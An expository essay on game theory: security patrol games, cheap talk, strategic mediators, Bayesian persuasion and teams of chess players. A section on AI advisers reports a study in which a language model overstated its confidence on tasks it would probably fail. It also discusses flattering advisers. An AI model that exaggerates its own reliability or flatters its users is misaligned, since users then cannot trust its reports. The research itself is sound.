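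In the duopoly, firm 1's owner could set such a program to count an extra 3 in revenue for every unit sold. If firm 2 used a learning program with accurate information, average sales would settle near 6 for firm 1 and 3 for firm 2, as they do with the visible sales bonus. Firm 2 wouldn't need to see the false figure, because its program would adapt to the quantities it encountered. If firm 1's owner secretly corrected the figure, firm 1 would gain only until firm 2's program adapted again. If both owners gave their programs the false figures that suited them best, each firm would again earn 11.52.

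## Patrols that guards do not carry out as planned

A visible contract helps a firm because its rival responds to it, and a patrol plan can help a security agency in a similar way. The agency can't guard everything at once, so it commits to a random schedule that works even if an attacker watches for weeks before striking. But the attacker responds to what the guards do, which may differ from the plan.

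In a security game, a defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker observes these frequencies and picks a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems that use such games. ARMOR schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns armed marshals to US flights. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves.

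Suppose one guard protects a warehouse and a shop. An attacker gets 3 from the warehouse or 1 from the shop if the guard is elsewhere, and nothing if the guard is there. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard is at the warehouse with probability p and otherwise at the shop, the attacker expects 3(1 − p) from the warehouse and p from the shop. The defender's best plan makes these equal by putting the guard at the warehouse 75% of the time, which limits the attacker's expected gain to 0.75.

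Now suppose the guard misses 20% of the warehouse shifts. The warehouse then has a guard only 60% of the time, and the attacker gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This loss of 0.45 is the largest that the general bound for zero-sum games allows, because the guard misses 15% of all shifts and each miss can raise the attacker's payoff by up to 3.

A defender who knows about the misses can schedule more warehouse shifts. Setting 3(1 − 0.8p) equal to p gives p = 88%, which limits the attacker's expected payoff to about 0.88 and avoids most of the loss that the misses cause. If the guard misses more than a third of the warehouse shifts, the best plan is to schedule every shift there, and the defender can't compensate for any further misses.

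### Officers who miss their train

Some patrols are harder to correct because one delay disrupts the rest of the schedule. The Los Angeles Metro let passengers board without passing through ticket gates, and sheriff's officers checked tickets on trains and in stations. A system called TRUSTS gave each team a randomly chosen list of checks tied to the train timetable. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that interruptions disrupted four of five early trials. Officers who stopped to write a citation, make an arrest or handle an emergency could miss their next train, and the list had no instructions for what to do then.

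Delle Fave and colleagues replaced the list of checks with a plan that gives probabilities for the next check at every combination of station and time. The plan allows for the chance that a check will overrun. Officers who fall behind enter their location in a phone app, which gives them a new list of checks from there.

In the model, riders know how often officers check their route, and they buy a $1.50 ticket unless the expected fine is lower. With a fine of $100, a 1.5% chance of being caught is enough to make them buy. The defender wants to maximize total revenue from tickets and fines, which makes this a zero-sum game.

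Delle Fave and colleagues simulated six teams patrolling the Red Line for three hours. Each check had some chance of causing a ten-minute delay. They compared the new plan with two simple ways of continuing a fixed schedule after a delay.

| What officers do after a delay | Fall in revenue as the chance of delay rises from 0% to 25% | Riders who don't pay when the chance of delay is 5% |
|---|---|---|
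| Return to base | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| Choose checks at random | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| Follow the new plan | 3.6% | Hardly more than without delays |

Without delays, 11.2% of riders evaded the fare under the fixed schedule. As delays become more likely, evasion rises much faster than revenue falls. At a 5% chance of delay, officers who return to base still bring in 73.5% as much revenue as those who follow the new plan, even though about three-quarters of riders evade the fare. Revenue falls more slowly partly because evaders pay fines. Evasion rises quickly because the best plan checks riders only as often as needed to make them pay, so a small drop in checks leads many to evade. A low rate of delay therefore weakens the revenue guarantee, but it is enough to make the prediction that most riders will buy tickets wrong.

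The field trial took place on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. The sheriff's department didn't want to test fixed schedules any further, so the comparison schedule chose each check at random, and officers could also update it after a delay. Two officers patrolled each day without knowing which type of schedule they had.

| Average per 30 minutes | New plan (11 days) | Random schedule (10 days) |
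|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Warnings | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Delays led to 18 updates under the new plan and 16 under the random schedule. Officers never chose to leave the new plan, but they chose to leave the random schedule on eight of the ten days because they thought they would catch more evaders elsewhere.

Under both schedules, officers caught about 16% of the passengers they checked. They caught more evaders under the new plan because it sent them to places where they could check more people. The trial was too short for riders to learn the patrol pattern, so it couldn't measure deterrence. It also couldn't measure the benefit of updating, because officers could update both schedules. Delle Fave and colleagues had no time to test whether sending officers to the busiest places would catch as many evaders, but they point out that riders would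 eventually learn to avoid such patrols.

### When the attacker is indifferent

In the warehouse example, both the attacker and the defender are indifferent between the two targets. In other games, the defender may care a great deal which of two targets the attacker picks, even when the attacker is indifferent. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (Yin, Jain and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with one guard and two targets, here called terminals A and B. The defender's payoff comes first.

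| | Guard present | Guard absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on A** | 10, −1 | 0, 1 |
| **Attack on B** | 0, −1 | −10, 1 |

The attacker prefers whichever terminal is guarded less often, while the defender would much rather face an attack on A. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. The defender therefore guards each terminal half the time, the attacker strikes A, and the defender's average payoff is 5. If the guard spends even slightly less time at B than planned, the attacker strikes B instead and the defender's payoff falls to about −5.

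The usual justification for this assumption is that the leader can break the tie by giving up only a little payoff, as in Conitzer's game. Guarding A 49% of the time and B 51% gives the defender a payoff of 4.9. But this works only if the guards' errors are too small to reverse the difference.

Ties between targets are common in security games. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, explain that if the attacker strictly preferred one target, the defender could usually gain by moving guards there from other targets until another target became equally attractive. The plan that is best if carried out exactly therefore tends to be one where a small error can change the attacker's choice.

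Yin and colleagues look for the plan that does best under the worst errors within set limits. Suppose the attacker may misjudge by up to 10 percentage points how often each terminal has a guard. The defender should then guard A just under 40% of the time and B just over 60%. The attacker will strike A even in the worst case, and the defender gets about 4. If the guards instead depart from the plan by up to 10 points, the same plan guarantees only about 3, because A may have a guard only 30% of the time. An observation error affects only the attacker's choice, but an execution error also changes how well the target is protected.

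### Allowing for nearly best replies

An attacker may also pick a slightly worse target for reasons the defender can't identify. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) handles this without modeling the cause. It sets a margin δ and considers every reply whose payoff to the follower (here, the attacker) is less than δ below the best available. The leader (the defender) assumes the follower will choose whichever of these replies is worst for the leader, and commits to the mixed strategy that does best under this assumption.

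In the terminals game, suppose the attacker might accept a target worth up to 0.2 less than the best one. If the defender guards A 45% of the time and B 55%, the attacker expects 0.1 from A and −0.1 from B. That difference is just large enough to exclude B, so the defender gets 4.5. Under the half-and-half plan, the same attacker might strike B and leave the defender with −5.

Gan and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists in every finite game for any δ above zero. Their definition has to exclude replies that are exactly δ worse than the best one. Otherwise, some games would have no equilibrium, because the leader could always do slightly better by moving closer to a limit without reaching it.

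They also show how much this caution can cost. Scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let Δ be the largest margin by which the leader can make any reply it chooses better for the follower than all the others. If δ is smaller than Δ, the leader's payoff in the robust equilibrium is at least

standard payoff − δ/Δ.

Suppose the leader plays the standard commitment with probability 1 − δ/Δ and, with probability δ/Δ, a mixed strategy that makes the desired reply better than the others by Δ. The desired reply is already a best reply to the standard commitment, so it is now better than the others by at least δ. The follower therefore chooses it, and the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the standard payoff.

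A tiny error can make a standard commitment fail, but a leader who prepares for the error loses at most an amount proportional to it. The same reasoning applies when guards depart slightly from the planned patrols, because the attacker's best reply to the actual patrols is then nearly a best reply to the planned ones. The defender also has to allow for the direct loss from absent guards, which is proportional to the error too.

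The bound doesn't apply if δ is larger than Δ, and the leader's payoff can then drop suddenly as δ grows. In one game with Δ = 0, even an arbitrarily small margin reduces the leader's payoff by a fixed amount. Choosing a suitable margin can also work better than extreme caution. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the standard commitment and a plan that assumes the follower will always choose the worst possible reply both fall short of the robust commitment by at least a quarter of the payoff range. They prove that finding a robust commitment is NP-hard, even approximately, so no known method is fast for all large games. The problem is manageable if the follower has only a few possible replies.

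*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) studies games with several successive moves. The leader knows only the ranges in which the follower's payoffs lie and prepares for the worst case. The paper also covers followers who plan only a few moves ahead. It still assumes that the follower breaks exact ties in the leader's favor.

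### Attackers who choose by logit response

A defender with data on past attacks can try to predict attackers' errors instead of preparing for the worst case, for example by assuming that attackers choose targets by logit response. Under the half-and-half plan in the terminals game, both terminals are equally attractive, so a logit attacker strikes each half the time, however high λ is. The defender then averages 0 rather than the 5 in the standard solution.

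At λ = 10, the defender does best by guarding A about 41% of the time and B about 59%. The attacker then strikes A 97% of the time, and the defender averages 3.9. At λ = 100, the best plan is closer to an even split, and the defender averages 4.8. The more precise the attacker, the closer the defender can get to 5, but only by keeping A slightly more attractive than B.

Small errors in the patrols also matter less against a logit attacker. Near the half-and-half plan, at λ = 10, moving one percentage point of guard time from one terminal to the other changes the defender's payoff by about 1. Against a perfect attacker, the same shift can cut the payoff from 5 to −5.1.

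Mutzari and colleagues use a more general model of this kind for games with several defenders. For example, two towns that share a police network may each prefer that the other be attacked, so no rule for breaking ties can favor both. They assume that the attacker rarely chooses a target that is clearly worse than the best one, and that the probability of choosing each target changes smoothly with the payoffs. A logit response with a high enough λ meets these conditions. They prove that such games have approximate equilibria that still hold if the attacker's payoffs change slightly.

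The logit model requires an estimate of λ, while the robust approach requires only a limit on how far the attacker's choice falls short of the best one. But the robust approach can be too cautious, because it ignores how likely each error is.

### Commitments the follower can't see clearly

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's best plan is often the same whether or not the attacker watches the patrols. If a team that can guard a set of targets can also guard any subset of it, every defender plan in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is also an equilibrium plan when the attacker can't observe it. ARMOR's airport patrols meet this condition. The result can fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

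Whether the attacker can observe the patrols may affect the defender's payoff even if it doesn't change the defender's plan. In the terminals game, the defender guards each terminal half the time in equilibrium either way. But an attacker who can't observe the patrols also strikes each terminal half the time in equilibrium, and the defender gets 0 instead of 5.

The 49–51 plan doesn't help in that case. If the attacker were sure to strike A, the defender could secretly send the guard there every time and get 10. An attacker who can't check the patrols has reason to suspect this, just as a rival firm has reason to doubt a hidden contract.

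In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) showed that even slight noise in what the follower sees can cause this problem. Turocy gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Follower: Yield | Follower: Resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Committed move** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: Other move** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 5 if the follower sees the move perfectly, but with any noise the only equilibrium without randomization gives the leader 4. Bagwell concluded that the slightest noise removes the advantage of moving first.

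Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. They proved that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the equilibrium with perfect observation, and that a theory for choosing among equilibria selects it. When the follower's information is right 99% of the time, the game has three equilibria.

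| How often the leader makes the committed move | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 4 |
| 1% of the time | 4.01 |
| 99% of the time | 4.99 |

In the equilibrium where the leader almost always makes the committed move, a report that the leader has made the other move is equally likely to be true or false. After such a report, the follower is therefore indifferent between yielding and resisting, and resists about 51% of the time, which is just enough to remove the leader's gain from switching. The leader loses about 0.01 compared with perfect observation, and when errors are rare, the loss is roughly equal to the error rate. In the equilibrium without randomization, the leader loses the entire value of commitment.

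In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the analysis to games with more players. Even a little noise eliminates some subgame perfect equilibria of the game without noise. But for nearly all payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome remains close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise.

A small cost of observing the leader's move can also undermine the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay such a cost, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. A follower who was already sure of the leader's move would have no reason to pay to see it, so the leader could switch unnoticed. Commitment regains its value in a quantal response equilibrium, because players who sometimes err can't be certain of each other's moves,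 and observing can then be worth the cost.

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction in an experiment with three variants of a similar game that differed in how reliable the follower's information was. Experienced players didn't behave as Bagwell predicted, and their choices gave some support to van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The published version of the paper reports on four variants and again finds no support for his prediction among experienced players.

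## Advice passed on or acted on by unreliable people

A person who relies on advice sees only what the adviser chooses to report, whereas the follower in Bagwell's game sees the leader's move itself, though not always clearly. An adviser whose goals differ from the listener's has a reason to mislead, but a noisy messenger or a listener who makes mistakes can reduce this problem.

### Advisers with different goals

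The regional director in the budget example always wants 0.1 more than the right figure, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the director already knows that figure, and head office sets the budget after hearing the director's report. If head office believed every report, the director would report 0.6 when the right figure was 0.5. Head office would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the director would report 0.7, and so on. Head office therefore can't take exact figures at face value.

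Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that vaguer reports can still be credible. Economists call such reports cheap talk because they are free to make and not binding. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through a case with the same numbers as the budget example. In the best equilibrium, the director reports only whether the right figure is below or above 0.3, and head office sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A director whose right figure is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets. Directors with lower figures prefer the low budget and those with higher figures prefer the high one, so no director has a reason to lie.

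If the loss is the squared distance between the budget and the right figure, head office's average loss is 0.0308, compared with 0.0833 without any report and zero if it knew the truth. Once the director's bias reaches 0.25, no report is credible, so head office has to decide alone.

### Messages that get lost

Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook has an example in which communication works only because some messages never arrive. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives the payoffs. The sender, here called the scout, knows whether the situation is A or B, which are equally likely. The receiver, here called the general, chooses X, Y or Z. In each pair of payoffs, the scout's comes first.

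| | General: X | General: Y | General: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation A** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Situation B** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If the general believed the scout's reports, the general would choose X in situation A and Z in situation B. But in B the scout gets 0 from Z and 1 from X, so the scout would report A in both situations. The general therefore ignores the reports and chooses Y, which gives the general 2 and the scout an average of 1.

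Now suppose the scout can only send a carrier pigeon, which gets lost half the time. The scout releases it in A and keeps it at home in B. If the pigeon arrives, the general knows the situation is A and chooses X. If it doesn't, the general thinks A has a probability of one-third, since the pigeon may have got lost. Y and Z are equally good for the general at that probability, and the general chooses Y. The scout no longer wants to send a false message in B, because silence leads to Y, the scout's favorite outcome there. The general now averages 2.25 and the scout 1.5.

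The original plan works only if the pigeon is unreliable enough. If it got lost only 40% of the time, silence would be stronger evidence of B, so the general would respond to silence with Z, and the scout would then want to release the pigeon in B as well. There is still an equilibrium in which the scout releases it in B a third of the time and the general answers silence with Y or Z equally often, but the general's average falls to 2.1. With a 60% loss rate the plan works, but the general gets only 2.2 because fewer useful messages arrive.

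Much rarer losses can help head office. Suppose 1 report in 126 goes missing, and the director uses this code.

| Right figure | Report | Budget if the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | None | 0.10 |
| 0.04 to 0.32 | "Medium" | 0.18 |
| Above 0.32 | "High" | 0.66 |

When head office receives no report, it sets a budget of 0.10 instead of 0.02, because about one time in six a report was sent but lost. The director always wants more than the right figure, so the larger budget gives a director with a very low figure less reason to exaggerate. Head office can therefore learn which of three ranges the figure is in. With direct talk, it could distinguish only two.

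Head office's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Blume and his co-authors calculate that the finer reports alone would cut the loss by 0.0028. The missing reports add back about 0.0004, and head office loses another 0.0015 because it can't tell a missing report from a deliberate silence. In their main model, an error replaces a message with a random one, but they show that lost messages work the same way.

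In "Noisy Talk", Blume, Board and Kawamura prove that a small enough amount of noise can help both sides for every bias below one-half except 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on (1 divided by twice a square number). For biases between one-quarter and one-half, where direct talk fails, any noise rate above zero and below one makes some communication possible. For a bias of 0.1, a noise rate of 1 in 126 is optimal because it brings the average loss down to 0.03. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no neutral mediator can do better, since the average loss for a bias of b is always at least b(1 − b)/3.

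If more than about 2.5% of reports went missing, head office would do worse with this three-part code than with direct talk. The benefit also requires both sides to know the error rate and use the same code, and there is always another equilibrium in which head office ignores every report. If the director had no bias, noise could only do harm. An error rate of ε would raise the average loss from zero to ε/12.

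People seem to share more information through a mediator. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) describes an experiment in which senders tended to give the same message whatever they knew when they talked directly, but varied the message with what they knew when they used a mediator. Mediation raised payoffs moderately, but senders consistently revealed less through a mediator than the theory predicts.

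### Go-betweens with their own goals

A person who passes on an expert's advice might have a stake in the decision. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves that this needn't hurt the decision-maker. Whatever the bias between the expert and the decision-maker, some self-interested mediator gives the decision-maker as high a payoff as the best neutral one would.

Suppose a clerk carries the scout's message and can secretly withhold it. A clerk who shared the general's goals would always deliver the message, since X is the general's best choice in A, and communication would fail just as it does without a go-between. So the general needs a clerk with a different bias. Suppose that in situation A the clerk gets 1 from X, 0 from Y and 4 from Z, which is the scout's worst outcome. If the general answers silence with Y three-quarters of the time and Z otherwise, the clerk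 gets 1 on average from either delivering or withholding the message, and so is willing to withhold half the messages. After silence, the probability of A is again one-third, so the general is willing to mix Y and Z. The scout still reports A and stays silent in B, and the general averages 2.25, as with the pigeon.

The clerk's bias has to be fairly strong. If Z were worth less than 2 to the clerk, the general would have to respond to silence with Z more than half the time to keep the clerk indifferent, and the scout would start sending false messages in B. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a similar arrangement in a ministry, where a junior official's information passes through a senior official with the opposite bias, who filters it before it reaches the minister. This filtering reduces the junior's incentive to distort the information.

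In the clerk example, the benefit comes entirely from random withholding. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, study chains of self-interested go-betweens. They find that in equilibria where no one randomizes, the go-betweens can't improve communication and their order in the chain makes no difference. Neither result has to hold once people randomize. Alonso (2022) likewise attributes much of the benefit of neutral and self-interested mediators to the noise they introduce.

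A go-between can help even if their bias points the same way as the expert's, but according to *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction*, only if the expert and the decision-maker could already communicate to some extent without help. Such a go-between couldn't help the scout and the general, for example, because their direct talk conveys no information.

### Persuading a judge who makes mistakes

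The director and the scout choose what to report after they learn the facts. Some advisers must decide how they will gather and disclose evidence before they know what it will show. Game theorists call this Bayesian persuasion. According to the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the ability to commit lets the adviser achieve more than cheap talk does.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 30%. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must disclose the full result. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases.

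The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, and half of those are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them. A judge who convicts when indifferent will convict 60% of defendants, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

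A logit judge who is indifferent convicts only half the time, so the same investigation leads to convictions in about 30% of cases. The prosecutor therefore gains nothing over telling the truth. To do better, the prosecutor has to incriminate fewer innocent people, which makes the evidence more convincing. The best investigation depends on the judge's precision λ.

| Judge | Convictions, original investigation | Convictions, best investigation | Chance of guilt after incriminating evidence | Correct verdicts, best investigation |
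|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| λ = 100 | 30% | 57% | 52% | 73% |
| λ = 10 | 30% | 44% | 62% | 81% |

A judge who makes some mistakes reaches more correct verdicts here than a perfect judge does. The prosecutor gives a perfect judge only just enough evidence to convict, so that judge is right 70% of the time, no more often than if they acquitted everyone. A less precise judge forces the prosecutor to investigate more honestly, and the better evidence outweighs the judge's errors.

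Bias can hurt the prosecutor more than noise does. Suppose the judge worries more about convicting the innocent than about acquitting the guilty, and convicts only if the chance of guilt is at least 55%. The original investigation then leads to no convictions. A prosecutor who knew about the higher standard could redesign the investigation and still get convictions in 55% of cases.

Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, study how much a sender loses by treating a logit listener as perfect. Their results cover listeners with two choices. If the sender, like the prosecutor, cares only about what the listener does, a scheme designed for a perfect listener can still earn at least half of the best possible payoff for any λ. The prosecutor's original investigation earns close to this minimum when λ is high, because it stays at 30% convictions while the best investigation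 approaches 60%. Feng and colleagues also prove that the best scheme reveals less as the listener becomes more precise.

The guarantee applies only to a particular kind of scheme. For example, a seller may have products of many qualities and a buyer who can't judge them. The seller can recommend the better ones as a group, then either describe each of the others honestly or label them all "not recommended". A perfectly rational buyer refuses the others either way. But a logit buyer sometimes takes a product that falls just short, and the seller loses those sales by grouping it with the worst ones. The second scheme can therefore do worse than the best possible scheme by an arbitrarily large factor.

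Feng and colleagues show that if the sender's payoff also depends on the facts, as when a video platform earns more from some videos than from others, no single scheme guarantees a fixed share of the best payoff for every λ, even when there are only two possible states of the world. If the sender can estimate λ to within some factor, a guarantee is possible again in the two-state case, but it weakens in proportion to that factor.

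### Competing AI advisers

An AI adviser may also have a stake in what its user decides. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever the user gives it a task. The agent knows its chance of success and reports it as high or low. Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, because if the user expected honesty, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, and the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

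They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true odds. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this pattern of reporting destroys 68% of the gains from delegating. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerates could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs.

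Competition among several advisers can help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who consults several AI systems about treatments. Each system's goals favor both patients' recovery and the drugs of the company that sponsors it. If every company has its own system and the systems are equally biased toward their sponsors, the biases cancel out, and the average of the systems' goals matches the doctor's goals even though no single system's goals do.

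In general, all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, approximates the user's payoff. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the constant is the same for every action and situation. Let ε be the largest remaining gap for any action in any situation. Here ε measures a difference in goals, not an error rate. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

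Each adviser first commits to a rule for how it will talk to the user, much as a company fixes a model before releasing it. The user sees the rules, talks to all the advisers and acts. Let V be the payoff the user would get from a single adviser with exactly the user's goals. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user gets at least

V − 2ε.

The proof assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action given everything the user and advisers collectively know. Starting from any equilibrium, if one adviser switches to the aligned adviser's rule, the user gets at least V, because the user could ignore the other advisers. The user's actions are also the same whichever adviser switches, because the user learns the best action in each case.

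The starting point is an equilibrium, so no adviser gains by switching, and the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs does not rise after the switch. Apart from the constant, which cancels, this average is always within ε of the user's payoff. Therefore V − ε is at most the user's equilibrium payoff plus ε, so the user's equilibrium payoff is at least V − 2ε.

This works only if the advisers respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gets 2 when the judge convicts a guilty defendant and 1 when the judge convicts an innocent one. A defense lawyer gets 2 when the judge acquits an innocent defendant and 1 when the judge acquits a guilty one. The judge's payoff is always the sum of the lawyers' payoffs. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty.

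If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor presents no evidence, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense presents evidence that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3. But a prosecutor who notices the defense's plan can raise their own payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth. The lawyers' plans are therefore not an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the judge gets the full payoff of 2.

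The setup resembles AI debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, but the advisers here care about what the user does rather than who wins.

### A user who chooses by logit response

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who reports their beliefs honestly during the conversations and then picks an action by logit response. Suppose the user has n possible actions and correct beliefs about their payoffs. Compared with always picking the best action, the user loses at most

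log(n)/λ,

where log is the natural logarithm. In a logit response, the log of each action's probability equals λ times its payoff minus a constant. Averaging this over the actions shows that the loss is at most the entropy of the user's choice divided by λ. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and with n actions it can't exceed log(n).

With two actions and λ = 10, the bound is 0.069. The true loss is never more than about 0.028, which occurs when one action is better than the other by about 0.13. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, n. With 100 actions and λ = 100, it is 0.046. If λ is below log(n), the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing.

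If an adviser can pass on everything it knows in a single message, the user's total loss from misaligned advisers and logit errors is at most 2ε + log(n)/λ. This bound rises gradually as the misalignment or the noise in choices increases.

The logit response also makes the proof less demanding in one way, because an aligned adviser only has to teach the user roughly what each action is worth. A small difference in what two advisers explain changes a logit user's probabilities only a little, just as a slight shift in patrols does for a logit attacker. A perfect user might change actions because of such a difference, so the outcome could depend heavily on which adviser switched to the helpful rule.

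When the advisers can't pass on everything at once, the theorem also assumes that the user's information and the advisers' information are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. For example, two noisy readings of the same blood test are substitutes. The assumption fails for two halves of a password, because each half is worthless alone. If the assumption holds, a long enough exchange of honest estimates brings the user close to the truth.

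The theorem's guarantee may require an extremely long conversation. With two actions and λ = 10, its formula doesn't guarantee a payoff above zero until the conversation has lasted more than 10¹⁹ rounds. A higher λ reduces the loss from logit errors but makes the user more sensitive to errors in the estimates, which raises the number of rounds further. This version of the theorem therefore describes a limit rather than what a user could expect from a real conversation.

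A third version avoids these assumptions by changing how the user deals with the advisers. The user tries all of them, then works only with the one that gives the highest expected payoff. In equilibrium the user again gets at least V − 2ε, even if no adviser could lead the user to the best possible action. If the user were getting less, any adviser could win the user over by switching to the aligned adviser's rule, and at least one would prefer the result. Rejected advisers have a reason to compete because they still care about what the user does.

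### How closely a mix of advisers matches a person

All three theorems are useful only if ε is small. One reason to expect a small ε is that developers may all try to match the user's goals but err in different directions. If their errors are independent and average zero, the average of a large enough group of advisers will probably be close to the user's goals. According to the paper's formula, with ten actions and ten possible situations, 1,659 advisers are enough for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.05. Adding more advisers doesn't remove an error that they all share, such as a tendency to flatter.

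Collina and colleagues tested the idea by giving a language model 100 rewordings of a prompt, which produced 100 advisers with slightly different preferences. In one test, the advisers judged 1,000 moral scenarios, and the target was the model's own answers to the original prompt. The best weighted mix of advisers had a 52% lower squared error than the best single adviser. In another test, the target was people's average ratings of films, and the best mix reduced the error by 75%, or by 71% if the weights had to add up to 1. A simple average did worse on the films than the best single adviser. In a third test, a weighted mix of nine language models' survey answers came closer to individual people's answers than any single model's did.

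These tests measure average error, while ε in the theorems is the largest error anywhere. A mix that is close on most questions can still be far off on an important one. The tests with moral scenarios also used a language model in place of a person.

In separate simulations, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria for three small games in which the user picks one of up to six advisers. The user's payoff usually exceeded the theorem's guarantee and otherwise equalled it. Adding a second adviser often increased the payoff substantially. The advisers were lines in a payoff table, so the results don't show whether real AI companies or models would compete in this way.

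### A user with biased judgment

The theorems allow the user to choose imprecisely, but they require the user to draw correct conclusions from the advisers' reports. Collina and colleagues list this requirement among the limits of their model. They also note that the advisers must reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute, and that the model covers advisers who commit to a rule in advance, not ones who adapt as they go.

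Suppose the best available evidence gives a drug a 40% chance of working. The user gets 1 for taking a drug that works or refusing one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is 0.4 for taking it and 0.6 for refusing. A user who consistently reads 40% as 60% will take the drug, even if every adviser reports accurately and ε is zero. Greater precision lowers this user's expected payoff, which is 0.42 at λ = 10, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The log(n)/λ bound still holds for the payoffs the user believes in, but not for the real ones.

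Biased judgment can also remove the pressure on advisers to be helpful. The proofs rely on the user recognizing a more helpful adviser and acting on its advice. Suppose a flattering adviser is worth 0.65 to the user but seems to be worth 0.95. If another adviser switches to a perfectly helpful rule worth 0.9, the user will still prefer the flattering one, which then has no need to improve.

The version in which the user picks one adviser can tolerate a limited bias of this kind. If the user misjudges each adviser's value by at most η but uses the chosen one correctly, then by the same proof the user loses at most the larger of 2ε and 2η. In the flattery example η is 0.3, so the user could lose as much as 0.6 even if the advisers' goals averaged out perfectly.

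## Chess engines paired with weaker partners

Partners in a chess team want the same result, unlike an adviser and a listener with different goals. But a strong player can still lose the game by leaving a weak partner in a position they can't handle. The strong player has to plan around the partner's weakness because it doesn't make opponents concede, whereas a manager's visible bias can.

Suppose a coin flip decides which partner makes each of the team's moves, and the strong player is choosing between a sharp move and a quiet one. After the sharp move, the team has a 90% chance of winning if the strong player also makes its next move. If the weak partner makes it, only one reply keeps that chance, and any other cuts it to 20%. The partner finds the right reply 30% of the time, so the team's chance is 41% when the partner moves next and 65.5% on average. After the quiet move, the team's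 chance is 80% if the strong player moves next and 70% if the partner does, or 75% on average. The sharp move would be better with a perfect partner, but the quiet move is better unless the partner would find the right reply at least about 57% of the time.

A weaker partner is more likely to go wrong when a plan needs several good moves in a row. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) models a player's choice between the two best moves as a logit response, where λ is the player's sensitivity to the difference in value between them. He sets λ at 0.01 per centipawn (a hundredth of a pawn) for beginners and 0.1 for experts. If the best move is always better by half a pawn, a beginner in this model plays the best move four times in a row 15% of the time, and an expert does so 97% of the time.

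### Teams of an engine and a human-like program

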